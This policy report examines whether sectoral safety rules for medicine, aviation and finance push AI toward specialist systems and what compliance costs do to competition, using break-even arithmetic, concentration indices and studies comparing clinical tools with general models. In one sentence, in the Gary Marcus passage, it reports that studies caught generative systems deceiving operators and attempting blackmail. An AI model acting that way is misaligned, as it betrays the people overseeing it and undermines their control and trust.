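# Do sectoral safety standards push AI towards sector-specific systems, and what do they do to competition?

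## Background: sector rules, general and specialist AI, and the two claims

Sectoral safety standards are binding safety requirements that governments set for one industry, such as medical devices, aircraft, road vehicles, machinery or banking. They apply regardless of the technology a product uses. A company that puts artificial intelligence (AI) into a heart monitor must meet the rules for heart monitors, just as it would with ordinary software.

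People who otherwise agree on little support using these rules on AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators that know their subjects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrollable AI, wants governments to treat AI companies like other high-impact industries, with legally binding safety standards that give companies a reason to innovate.

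Two predictions recur in this debate. The shift claim is that enforcement makes unsafe deployment costly and so moves development towards sector-specific systems, which are AI products that a company builds and tests for one industry. The competition claim is that the burden of compliance drives out small firms or keeps new ones from starting, leaving the market to fewer firms.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a strict rule makes approval unattainable for an all-purpose medical assistant but fairly cheap for a program that reads one kind of scan. Dozens of small companies might each release such a program, making the market both more specialised and less concentrated. But if only the two richest AI companies could afford approval, and both kept selling their existing general assistants, competition would suffer without any move towards specialised AI.

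### What a sectoral safety standard requires

In this report, a "sectoral safety standard" is a binding requirement. Engineers use "standard" for a technical document that an industry body writes and that companies may follow or ignore. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that European law sets broad binding requirements and leaves the detail to these documents, and that a company that follows an officially adopted one is presumed to meet the law.

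Most of the work comes before sale. In established sectors, Pouget and Zuhdi write, the maker lists the hazards that could arise from using or misusing the product and grades each by severity and likelihood. It then reduces the risks in a set order, first removing hazards through design where it can, then adding guards against those that remain, and finally warning the user about the rest. For example, the maker of a surgical instrument rounds its edges before turning to warning labels. The maker must also produce evidence that these steps worked, and for riskier products a regulator or an independent body checks that evidence. In the European Union, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets its legal requirements is called conformity assessment.

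After sale, the maker must still monitor how the product performs, update its risk file and act when new dangers appear. In medicine it must also report certain injuries and malfunctions to the regulator. Penalties for breaching these duties range from fines to recalls and, most seriously for a business, loss of the right to sell. Verification cost is what a company spends to show a regulator that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

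A horizontal rule applies across industries. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), describe the horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation covering the many effects AI can have, and contrast it with a "vertical" approach with separate rules for separate applications. Most of the EU AI Act is horizontal. A sectoral safety standard covers fewer industries than a horizontal AI rule but more technologies. A medical device standard, for example, would bind the maker of a heart monitor with no AI in it. The two kinds of rule can overlap, so an AI medical device in Europe may have to meet both.

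Liability applies later still, when an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. No official inspects the product in advance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, which is why courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by telephone. The maker of a model with thousands of possible uses can often argue that it could not have foreseen the harm either. The timing also affects competition. When rules require safety evidence in advance, a start-up must pay for it before earning anything, whereas a lawsuit is a distant possibility, and a company with few assets cannot lose more than it owns.

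### Intended use

Whether a sector's rules apply to a product often depends on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. For example, a phone app might ask users each morning how they slept and use an algorithm to find patterns in their answers. The company can sell the same code as a sleep diary for people who want better habits or as a tool that diagnoses insomnia disorder. The diary will usually fall outside medical device law, while the diagnostic tool is covered by it and needs evidence to support its claim.

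Very small changes in wording can determine whether a product has a medical purpose. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance from the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives the example of a product that supports treatment of poor sleep. The product has no medical purpose if the maker offers it only for well-being and only for sleep problems below the clinical level, but it gains one if the maker adds that the poor sleep may be part of a condition such as insomnia disorder or major depression.

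The software's function also matters. Under the British guidance, a digital diary that plots a person's depression scores on a graph is too simple to be a medical device, provided that users can easily check the result. A version that compares the scores with an average and puts a red flag on the high ones is no longer too simple. Any function that uses AI to process data is also complex enough, so whether an AI product in this field is a medical device generally depends on its purpose.

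A maker cannot fully control a product's intended use by adding a disclaimer. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the online US federal code, defines the term as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can reveal that intent. The MHRA takes a similar approach. If a company's website mentions only well-being but its social media posts suggest that its app lowers the risk of depression, the company must either comply with the device rules or drop the suggestion and make sure that nobody uses the app for a medical purpose.

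### Models, products and the two meanings of "shift"

The model layer is the trained model, and the product layer is the finished system that a user or regulator sees, including its interface, instructions and stated purpose. One company may make both, but often a general developer makes a model for many purposes and a specialist developer builds or adapts AI for a single sector.

Models come in two broad kinds. A specialist model learns one task from examples labelled with the right answers, such as scans labelled by doctors. A general-purpose model is not trained for one particular use. A language model learns to fill in missing words across an enormous amount of text, and can then summarise a contract or answer questions about a rash. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on examples from one field. Wang and colleagues still count the fine-tuned model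 as general-purpose, because it relies on the same broad internal representation and fine-tuning only modifies a model that already works.

Sector regulators mostly regulate products rather than the models underneath them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that new devices rely on foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) that "may not themselves be medical devices". Smartphones set a precedent. According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, a phone maker does not become a medical device manufacturer merely because someone could run a regulated medical app on its phone.

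Three products show why the layers matter. The scan reader contains a specialist model that only detects bleeding in brain scans. The report writer drafts radiology reports for hospitals; a specialist developer built it on a general-purpose model licensed from a general developer. The chatbot answers questions on any subject, and people use it to ask what is wrong with them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but describes the company's new health section as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

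"Sector-specific" can describe the model or the product, so the shift claim has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that developers turn to narrower models, and the weak reading is that they turn to narrower products, whatever kind of model those products use.

| If this product gains ground on the chatbot | Narrower model (strong reading)? | Narrower product (weak reading)? |
|---|---|---|
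| Scan reader | Yes | Yes |
| Report writer | No | Yes |

Growth in medical use of the chatbot itself does not count as a shift on either reading. If hospitals replaced report-writing tools with scan-reading tools, the models would become narrower, although the products were already sector-specific. A health section inside a general chatbot is a borderline case, because it has a narrower purpose than the chatbot around it, but the same company runs both and may use much the same model.

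Advocates do not all have the same reading in mind. The White House speaks of "sector-specific AI applications", and the report writer would fit that description. In Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for "Tool AI", controllable systems that people use as tools, including capable but narrow ones. This comes closer to the strong reading, though his category also includes general systems of modest ability. Report writers that run on a general-purpose model would do little to reassure someone who is worried about the model itself.

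A sectoral safety standard does not name a kind of model, so on both readings the shift has to come through the cost of proving safety. Rules that do name a technique can steer developers more directly, and sometimes badly. Wang and colleagues cite European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier. The think tank CERRE (2025) raises a related concern that parts of the EU AI Act could lock in particular technologies and business arrangements. A shift of that kind would result from how legislators drafted the rule, and would be little evidence about the effects of safety enforcement in general.

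### Compliance costs, entry and concentration

A fixed compliance cost, such as the cost of a clinical trial, is the same whether the product later reaches one hospital or a hundred. A variable compliance cost grows with sales, as when a company must review a safety log for each customer.

Suppose a company earns $100 on every licence after the cost of serving the customer, and faces a fixed compliance cost of $1 million. It must sell 10,000 licences to cover that cost. If the fixed cost rises to $3 million, it must sell 30,000. The same increase has little effect on a rival with 500,000 customers, whose compliance cost per licence rises from $2 to $6. A variable charge of $5 per licence, by contrast, would reduce earnings on each sale by the same amount at both firms.

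Fixed costs of this kind are a barrier to entry, because a newcomer must meet them before it can compete. They can weaken competition even if no existing firm closes. A company may also have to repeat much of the verification for each new intended use. The cost is then fixed with respect to sales but rises with the range of intended uses, so it is relevant to both claims.

Concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The HHI is close to zero in a market of very many small firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above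 that.

In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a new safety rule makes the smallest firm leave and its customers spread among the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become about 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent, and the index rises to about 3,580. If all the customers went to the largest firm instead, the index would reach 3,800. By comparison, the U.S. Department of Justice presumes that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points. That presumption does not apply when a firm closes, but the change in concentration is calculated the same way.

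The answer also depends on which market one measures. Fifty companies might sell hospital software with equal market shares, which gives an index of only 200, while all renting their models from the same two suppliers. Wang and colleagues attribute immense market power to the few providers of general-purpose models, on whom downstream firms depend. A sector rule could reduce the number of firms selling products without affecting the number supplying models, or the reverse. The index also covers only existing firms, so it misses start-ups that never began because of the cost of approval.

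### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence on the shift claim is a change in what developers build after a regulator tightens or loosens a rule, compared with a similar industry or country where the rule did not change. A count of specialist products in a regulated industry is much weaker evidence, because developers may have built them when general-purpose models did not yet exist, or because they were cheaper or more accurate. Testing the strong reading also requires information about the model inside each product. For the weak reading, it is enough to know what makers claim their products are for and to have some check on how people use them. If a company merely rewrites its disclaimer and the public keeps bringing the same questions to the same chatbot, only the stated purpose has narrowed.

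Testing the competition claim requires records of entry, exit and market share before and after a rule takes effect, with small firms separated from large ones and a comparison group. Estimates of compliance costs don't by themselves show harm to competition, because firms can often absorb the costs or pass them on to customers. A rise in the concentration index is also ambiguous, especially at the model layer, where the expense of training large models would favour a few rich companies under any law. It would count against the claim if small firms kept entering at the same rate after a rule tightened, or if official approval won them customers who would otherwise have bought only from well-known companies.

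## Why safety rules might favour specialist systems, and what the argument assumes

The argument that sectoral safety standards push developers towards specialist systems rests on four premises. Enforcement must make it costly to deploy an unsafe system. Showing that a specialist system is safe must cost less than showing that a general one is. Specialist systems must work well enough for customers to want them. Developers must respond by changing what they build, rather than by absorbing the cost, rewording the product's stated purpose or leaving the sector.

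All four assumptions have to hold. If a regulator made general assistants almost impossible to approve, but specialist tools missed too many diagnoses, hospitals would buy neither. The rule would reduce the amount of medical AI without shifting it towards narrower systems.

### Who makes the argument

The most detailed proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy means acting over many steps without much human supervision. Generality means performing a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A system's tier depends on how many of these properties it has to a high degree, and the largest systems have their own tier.

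| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One | No requirement | Safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of a company assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
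| 4 | Computing power above a set threshold | Ban, pending international agreement | Ban, pending international agreement |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, belongs in Tier 1. It outperforms any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3, a language model that can answer PhD-level science questions and many other kinds of question, belongs in Tier 2. A company with an expert-level system can therefore face an audit instead of a numerical risk limit by making the system narrow.

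The Institute's tiers directly burden generality, and ordinary sector rules contain nothing like them. A medical device regulator assesses whether a device is safe for its stated purpose, and does not demand more evidence because the model inside could also write poetry. If the tiers moved developers towards narrower models, that would be weak evidence about the effect of enforcing medical or aviation standards.

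Even under the tiers, a system can qualify for lighter requirements by being less competent as well as by being narrower. The Institute puts GPT-3, an early language model that was general but often wrong, in the same tier as AlphaFold. Making o3 either less competent or narrower would lower its tier.

Anthony Aguirre proposes similar exemptions in liability law. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he recommends strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence, and personal criminal liability in some cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. He expects these incentives to "channel AI development toward safer alternatives", which is almost identical to the fourth premise.

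Aguirre's more specific prediction, that companies will specialise, depends on another policy. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he expects companies to invest in making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised once governments cap the computing power that goes into AI. He thinks this would probably leave more room for start-ups. Such a cap would stop the largest models however easy they were to verify, so its effects also would not test whether safety standards shift development towards specialist systems.

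Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and another co-founder of the Institute, relies more heavily on the comparison with existing regulators. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira hosts a debate between Tegmark and a former White House adviser on AI policy. Tegmark wants AI companies to give independent experts quantitative evidence of benefits and harms, as drug companies do, without the regulator dictating the design. By his rough estimate, leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety, whereas drug companies spend heavily on trials because the first to meet the standard can make a great deal of money. He expects the same incentive to produce controllable AI tools, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

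Some of the standards Tegmark proposes are closer to horizontal rules than sectoral ones. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he would start with child safety, including the risk that AI products increase suicide among children, and then add standards against helping terrorists make biological weapons. A general chatbot would have to meet both sets of standards whatever industry its customers worked in.

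Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a technical case for specialisation that does not depend on regulation. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he urges the industry to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". Goforth reproduces his safety argument in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Studies have caught generative systems deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail, and Marcus argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems will not do this because they operate within much narrower limits. That is a good reason to expect fewer kinds of failure from a narrow system, but the remaining kinds, such as a driving system hitting a cyclist, may not be rare.

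### Enforcement has to reach both kinds of system

A company deciding whether to comply with a safety rule will compare the cost of compliance with the expected cost of breaking the rule. Suppose safety testing costs $10 million, the fine for skipping it is $50 million, and the regulator catches one offender in ten. The expected fine is $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip the tests. If the regulator catches three in ten, the expected fine rises to $15 million and testing becomes cheaper. Changes in enforcement can therefore change what companies do even when the written standards stay the same.

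The argument also depends on the rule covering general systems, but a chatbot that people consult about their symptoms may have no medical intended use and so fall outside the rule. If the regulator demands evidence from the maker of a scan reader but not from the maker of the chatbot, stricter enforcement raises only the specialist's costs. That would favour the general system, even if the scan reader were easy to verify.

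### Why a narrow system may be easier to verify

Wang and colleagues give the most careful defence of the second premise. They argue that three properties make tests of a task-specific system useful to a regulator. The tests are targeted, because the developer trained the system for a known task and an evaluator can measure how well it performs that task. They are well scoped, because the evaluator can define the range of inputs the system will receive. They are reproducible, because another evaluator can check the result using the same inputs, outputs and measures.

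The developer of the scan reader described earlier, for example, keeps back some brain scans during training and has doctors establish which ones show bleeding. After training, it runs the system on those scans and counts the missed bleeds and false alarms. The hospital knows that the product will receive only brain scans, so the counts are some evidence of how it will perform in use. The test can still mislead, for example if the scans come from one hospital with unusual patients, and Wang and colleagues accept that testing task-specific systems has its own technical difficulties.

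All three properties weaken for general-purpose AI, which has no single task to test. Evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues say those scores are often only tenuously linked to performance on real tasks. Further training or a reworded prompt can also make a model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

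To meet Aguirre's standard for a safety guarantee, a regulator would need a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For the scan reader, that might be the share of bleeds it misses. For the chatbot, someone first has to decide which questions to count, because the failure rate on questions about headaches would be a poor guide to the rate on questions about drug doses. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can test in advance how a system will use a tool that does not yet exist.

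Dean Ball raises the same problem in his debate with Tegmark, as an objection to the whole scheme. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for many positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as evidence that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Ball asks what the equivalent statements would be for an extremely general system. His objection weakens the case for a single AI regulator but strengthens the second premise, because a regulator that insisted on such statements would cause the most trouble for developers of general systems. Ball doubts that the regulator would stay focused on such statements. He expects threatened industries to use its broad powers to block useful technology, which could also hurt specialist products.

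The difficulty Wang and colleagues describe is greatest when evaluators test a model by itself. They argue that many harms appear only when a model is combined with an application, and they recommend regulating uses. The report writer falls between the scan reader and the chatbot. Its maker can restrict it to radiology reports, collect examples from the hospitals that will use it, and have radiologists check its reports for mistakes. These tests have a defined target and scope even though the underlying model can do many other things.

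Some of the uncertainty remains after a developer adapts a general model to one field. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), a technical paper on this kind of adaptation, notes that the adapted model inherits many behaviours that its target benchmark does not measure. It treats these mainly as an asset, since a financial assistant needs to follow unfamiliar instructions and a medical one needs ordinary reading comprehension. A regulator might see them as untested functions. Verifying the report writer should therefore cost less than verifying the chatbot but more than verifying a product that can only classify scans.

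The specialist's advantage also depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. The Fortune commentary proposes that AI companies run safety management systems. Regulators would then assess a company's procedures instead of requiring tests on every possible use. If a regulator accepted one set of procedures for all of a company's products, a developer of general systems could spread the cost over many sectors. The specialist would lose much of its advantage, even if the regulator took safety just as seriously.

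### A break-even example

The following figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars. A specialist developer spends 20 on building a system for one sector and 10*s* on verifying it, where *s* is the strictness of the rule, measured by how much evidence the regulator demands. A general developer spends 100 on a model that it sells in 20 sectors, or 5 per sector. A general system is *k* times as expensive to verify as a specialist one under the same rule, so the general developer also spends 10*ks* on verification in each sector.

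| Strictness (*s*) | Specialist's cost | General developer's cost, *k* = 1 | General developer's cost, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 50 | 35 | 65 |

When *k* = 1, a stricter rule adds the same amount to both bills, so the general system stays 15 cheaper. When *k* = 2, the general developer's bill rises twice as fast as the specialist's. Each developer pays 35 at *s* = 1.5, and the specialist system is cheaper under any stricter rule.

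For other values of *k*, setting the two costs equal (20 + 10*s* = 5 + 10*ks*) gives *s* = 1.5 / (*k* − 1). The specialist becomes cheaper above *s* = 3 if *k* is 1.5, and above *s* = 0.5 if *k* is 4. If *k* is 1 or less, it is never cheaper. Stricter rules therefore favour specialists only if general systems cost more to verify, because strictness multiplies that extra cost.

The general developer saves the 15 in this calculation by spreading its development cost across sectors. It can do this because it only has to fine-tune its model for a new task, whereas Wang and colleagues note that the developer of a task-specific model usually has to rebuild it from scratch. The saving shrinks as fewer sectors remain open. With only 10 sectors, the development cost per sector rises to 10, and the break-even point at *k* = 2 falls from 1.5 to 1. Strict rules in some sectors could therefore make a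 general developer less competitive in others.

A general developer that has already built its model is harder to displace. It cannot recover the original 100, so to enter another sector it only has to cover the cost of verification there. With *k* = 2, it can undercut the specialist as long as 20*s* is less than 20 + 10*s*, which is true when *s* is below 2.

In a small market, specialists may never take over, however strict the safety rule. Suppose an AI product can earn at most 30 in some sector, and *k* is 2. The specialist can then cover its costs up to *s* = 1, and the general developer up to *s* = 1.25. The general system is cheaper throughout that range, and neither company would enter under a stricter rule. In this example the specialist can take over only in a sector worth more than 35, so the shift claim should be more plausible for radiology than for a minor branch of veterinary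 medicine.

### What developers might do instead

Some people who are not worried about powerful AI also support the fourth premise. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, argues that American consumers are too valuable to give up, so companies will design products to fit sensible sector rules. Her example is Europe's data protection law, which she says pushed firms to be more inventive about compliance. Her argument is about products, and a company could adapt a product to sector rules without changing the underlying model.

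Keeping the general-purpose model may also be the cheapest response. Suppose a third company in the example makes the report writer. It pays 8 to license a general-purpose model and adapt it to radiology. Because the product does only one job, verifying it costs 1.2 times as much as verifying a specialist model. The total cost is 8 + 12*s*, which is lower than the chatbot's at *k* = 2 if *s* is above 0.375, and lower than the specialist model's if *s* is below 6. At *s* = 1.5, the report writer costs 26 and the other two cost 35 each.

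These numbers are also invented, but their ordering is plausible because the company avoids most of the cost of building a model and most of the difficulty of verifying an unlimited range of uses. If costs work roughly this way, moderately strict rules will lead to narrower products that still contain general-purpose models. That would confirm the weak reading of the shift claim but not the strong one.

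A developer can also narrow a product's stated uses without changing the product. Adding "not for medical use" to a chatbot's terms costs almost nothing, and where the regulator accepts the wording, *s* drops to zero for that product. The example assumes each company simply compares costs, whereas game-theoretic models can also include how rivals and suppliers respond.

### Specialist products and specialist models in medicine

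Safety rules can shift the market towards specialist systems only if those systems are good enough to replace general ones. Tegmark, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, sees no reason to believe that advances in healthcare or science require vastly more complex and opaque systems. Wasi (2026), in *Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization*, goes further and calls the pursuit of large generalist models fundamentally misaligned with high-risk work in biomedicine. Recent comparisons in medicine lend some support to both views, but the support is stronger for specialist products than for specialist models.

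The largest test with practising doctors favours a specialist product. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two answers without knowing which system had written them, and said which was better on five measures. The study involved 149 doctors.

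OpenEvidence came first on every measure. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points, while Claude and Gemini were close to even and GPT-5.5 was 21.1 points below even. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on the quality of sources, at 38.8 points. Ties were common, however, and doctors judged its answer more accurate than Claude's in only 38.1 per cent of direct comparisons.

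There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although independent academics agreed the plan and analysed the data. Only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors who did not already use it, and it shrank to 14.1 points on accuracy when the questions came from HealthBench, a public benchmark, rather than from its own users. GPT-5.5 may also have scored lower because its answers were usually the shorter of the two, as every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer.

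A study in *Nature Medicine* the same month reached the opposite conclusion. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two clinical tools (UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence) with three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, with other AI models as judges. After reviewers objected that the benchmark answers might have been in the general models' training data, the researchers added 100 real clinical questions. Twelve doctors graded the answers without knowing the source of each, and the general models did better again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

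The source of the questions might explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that theirs came from OpenEvidence, while the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may take different problems to different tools, so each kind of system may have done better on the questions its own users ask. Oermann's own work also suggests that the task matters. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of hospital work.

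A third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), measured harm with a benchmark built from 100 cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Panels of doctors rated thousands of possible actions for how much good or harm they would do. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates and, as a group, beat the four best general models. The clinical tools' performance also fell less when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case.

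All four clinical tools use retrieval, meaning they search a collection of documents and give the model relevant passages before it answers. A developer can add this product feature to a general-purpose model. The tools' standing instructions may also explain part of their advantage. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions. Feng and colleagues likewise credit targeted engineering and customisation for OpenEvidence's lead. These results are good evidence that specialist products can do the job, but they don't show whether the underlying model has to be specialist.

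*MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models could draw the overall conclusion from a set of medical studies, and compared Gemma, an open model from Google, with MedGemma, its medically trained version. MedGemma did better when both had to rely on what they had learned in training. When both received the source documents, neither doctors nor AI judges found a significant difference. The paper concludes that, for this kind of task, a better retrieval system may help more than a specialised model.

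Medical training often improves a model, but general models keep improving too. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17 and 20 per cent higher than the general models they are based on. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score in the comparison. A specialist developer may therefore spend a year improving a model only for the next general release to overtake it. That would make the 20 in the break-even example a recurring cost.

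The extra training sometimes brings little benefit or makes a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of decision support for HIV care, medically tuned models other than MedGemma did not beat general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found little difference between the two types at critiquing biomedical papers, with only one pair of models differing significantly. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on a field's texts made a model worse at predicting text from that field.

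The case for specialised training is clearest when a hospital needs a small model. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained models further on German medical text. After this training, one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was about 3.5 times as likely as before to win a comparison with a general model of 24 billion. That could mean a rise from 10 to 35 per cent, so the larger model may still have been ahead. The specialised models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

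Nearly all of these medical models began as general-purpose models and remain so under Wang and colleagues' definition. The experiments provide very little evidence about the scan reader, whose task its developer can define exactly. For a job that requires reading a patient's history, following an unusual request and writing an explanation, the realistic alternative to a general-purpose model is usually an adapted version of one. The strong reading is therefore most plausible for jobs with a fixed kind of input and a short list of possible outputs.

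### Finance and law

There is much less evidence for finance and law. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance. But about half of its training text was general, and its results are weak evidence about the models now on sale.

*SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) offers a more recent but indirect comparison. It trained small add-on components, known as adapters, to specialise a general model in particular fields, and compared each with a single adapter that served every field. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the specialised version better in 58 per cent of comparisons in clinical medicine but only 45 per cent in personal finance. Both specialised versions beat a model that had all its parameters retrained. Specialisation therefore didn't help in finance relative to a shared adapter, but the paper tested training methods, not the products that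 banks buy.

The best available reason for scepticism in law comes from *Self-Specialized Teachers*, which observes that answering a legal question takes general reasoning before it takes legal knowledge. A dispute over a building contract, for example, may depend on engineering, accounting and the meaning of an email. A product that flags missing clauses in standard leases could avoid most of this reasoning and would be much easier to verify. A strict safety rule might favour that product and still leave law firms with nothing to replace a general assistant.

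### What benchmarks miss about safety in use

Most of these comparisons measure the quality of answers, but a regulator needs to know what happens when people act on those answers. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) calls benchmark accuracy a poor proxy for clinical safety. It cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5 to 13 per cent of chatbot replies to real patients' questions to be unsafe. Exam scores can miss such failures because an exam sets the question and usually supplies the facts needed to answer it.

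In the study by Wu and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an urgent test. Multiple-choice exams rarely detect omissions, because the right action is already among the options. The study also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the AI systems. A regulator that looked only at the harm an AI product might cause could therefore keep a useful one off the market.

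The result also depends on who judges the answers. Feng and colleagues had three AI models judge the same comparisons as the doctors. The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is a reason for caution about *SemiAdapt-Instruct* and MedGemma's advantage in *MedMeta*, which both depend on AI judges. If doctors have to check the answers, automation alone can't make testing cheap for either general or specialist developers.

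How well a product works in practice also depends on its user. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often left out good recommendations from the model and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. A product's test score can therefore overstate its benefit to patients, and an interface that helps doctors notice important recommendations might improve safety more than a better model would.

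No study has yet settled whether patients do better with either kind of system. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is insufficient evidence that any of these tools will improve patient outcomes. Some doctors already use both. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for second opinions on difficult cases. If verification costs drove general models out of hospitals, a doctor like him would still have the lookup tool but could get that second opinion only by using the general model on his own phone.

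## Formal models: regulating the general developer, the specialist or both

The break-even example assumed that each company's costs did not depend on what the other did. That is reasonable when a specialist and a general developer sell rival products. But the maker of the report writer builds on a general developer's model, so a rule that binds either company changes what is profitable for the other. Several formal models of these effects show fairly clearly where a safety rule should apply and who profits from it, but they show much less about whether it makes AI narrower.

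### Should the rule differ by sector?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, which they call a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

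Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. In the paper's numerical illustration, the initial probability that one is coming is 20 per cent, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability. By Bayes's rule, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and to about 3 per cent after 40.

A planner who counts all the damage switches a sector to the new technology when

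gain in output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

where *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss covers future damage as well as the output that the old technology would have produced. Sectors with little potential for damage pass this test early. The others wait until *μ* is lower and the new technology's advantage is larger.

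The best adoption path therefore starts slowly and speeds up. Suppose the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, half of the sectors could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under the paper's formula, 3 per cent of sectors use the new technology after 20 years, 29 per cent after 30 and 78 per cent after 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. This result depends on the assumption that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant instead, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

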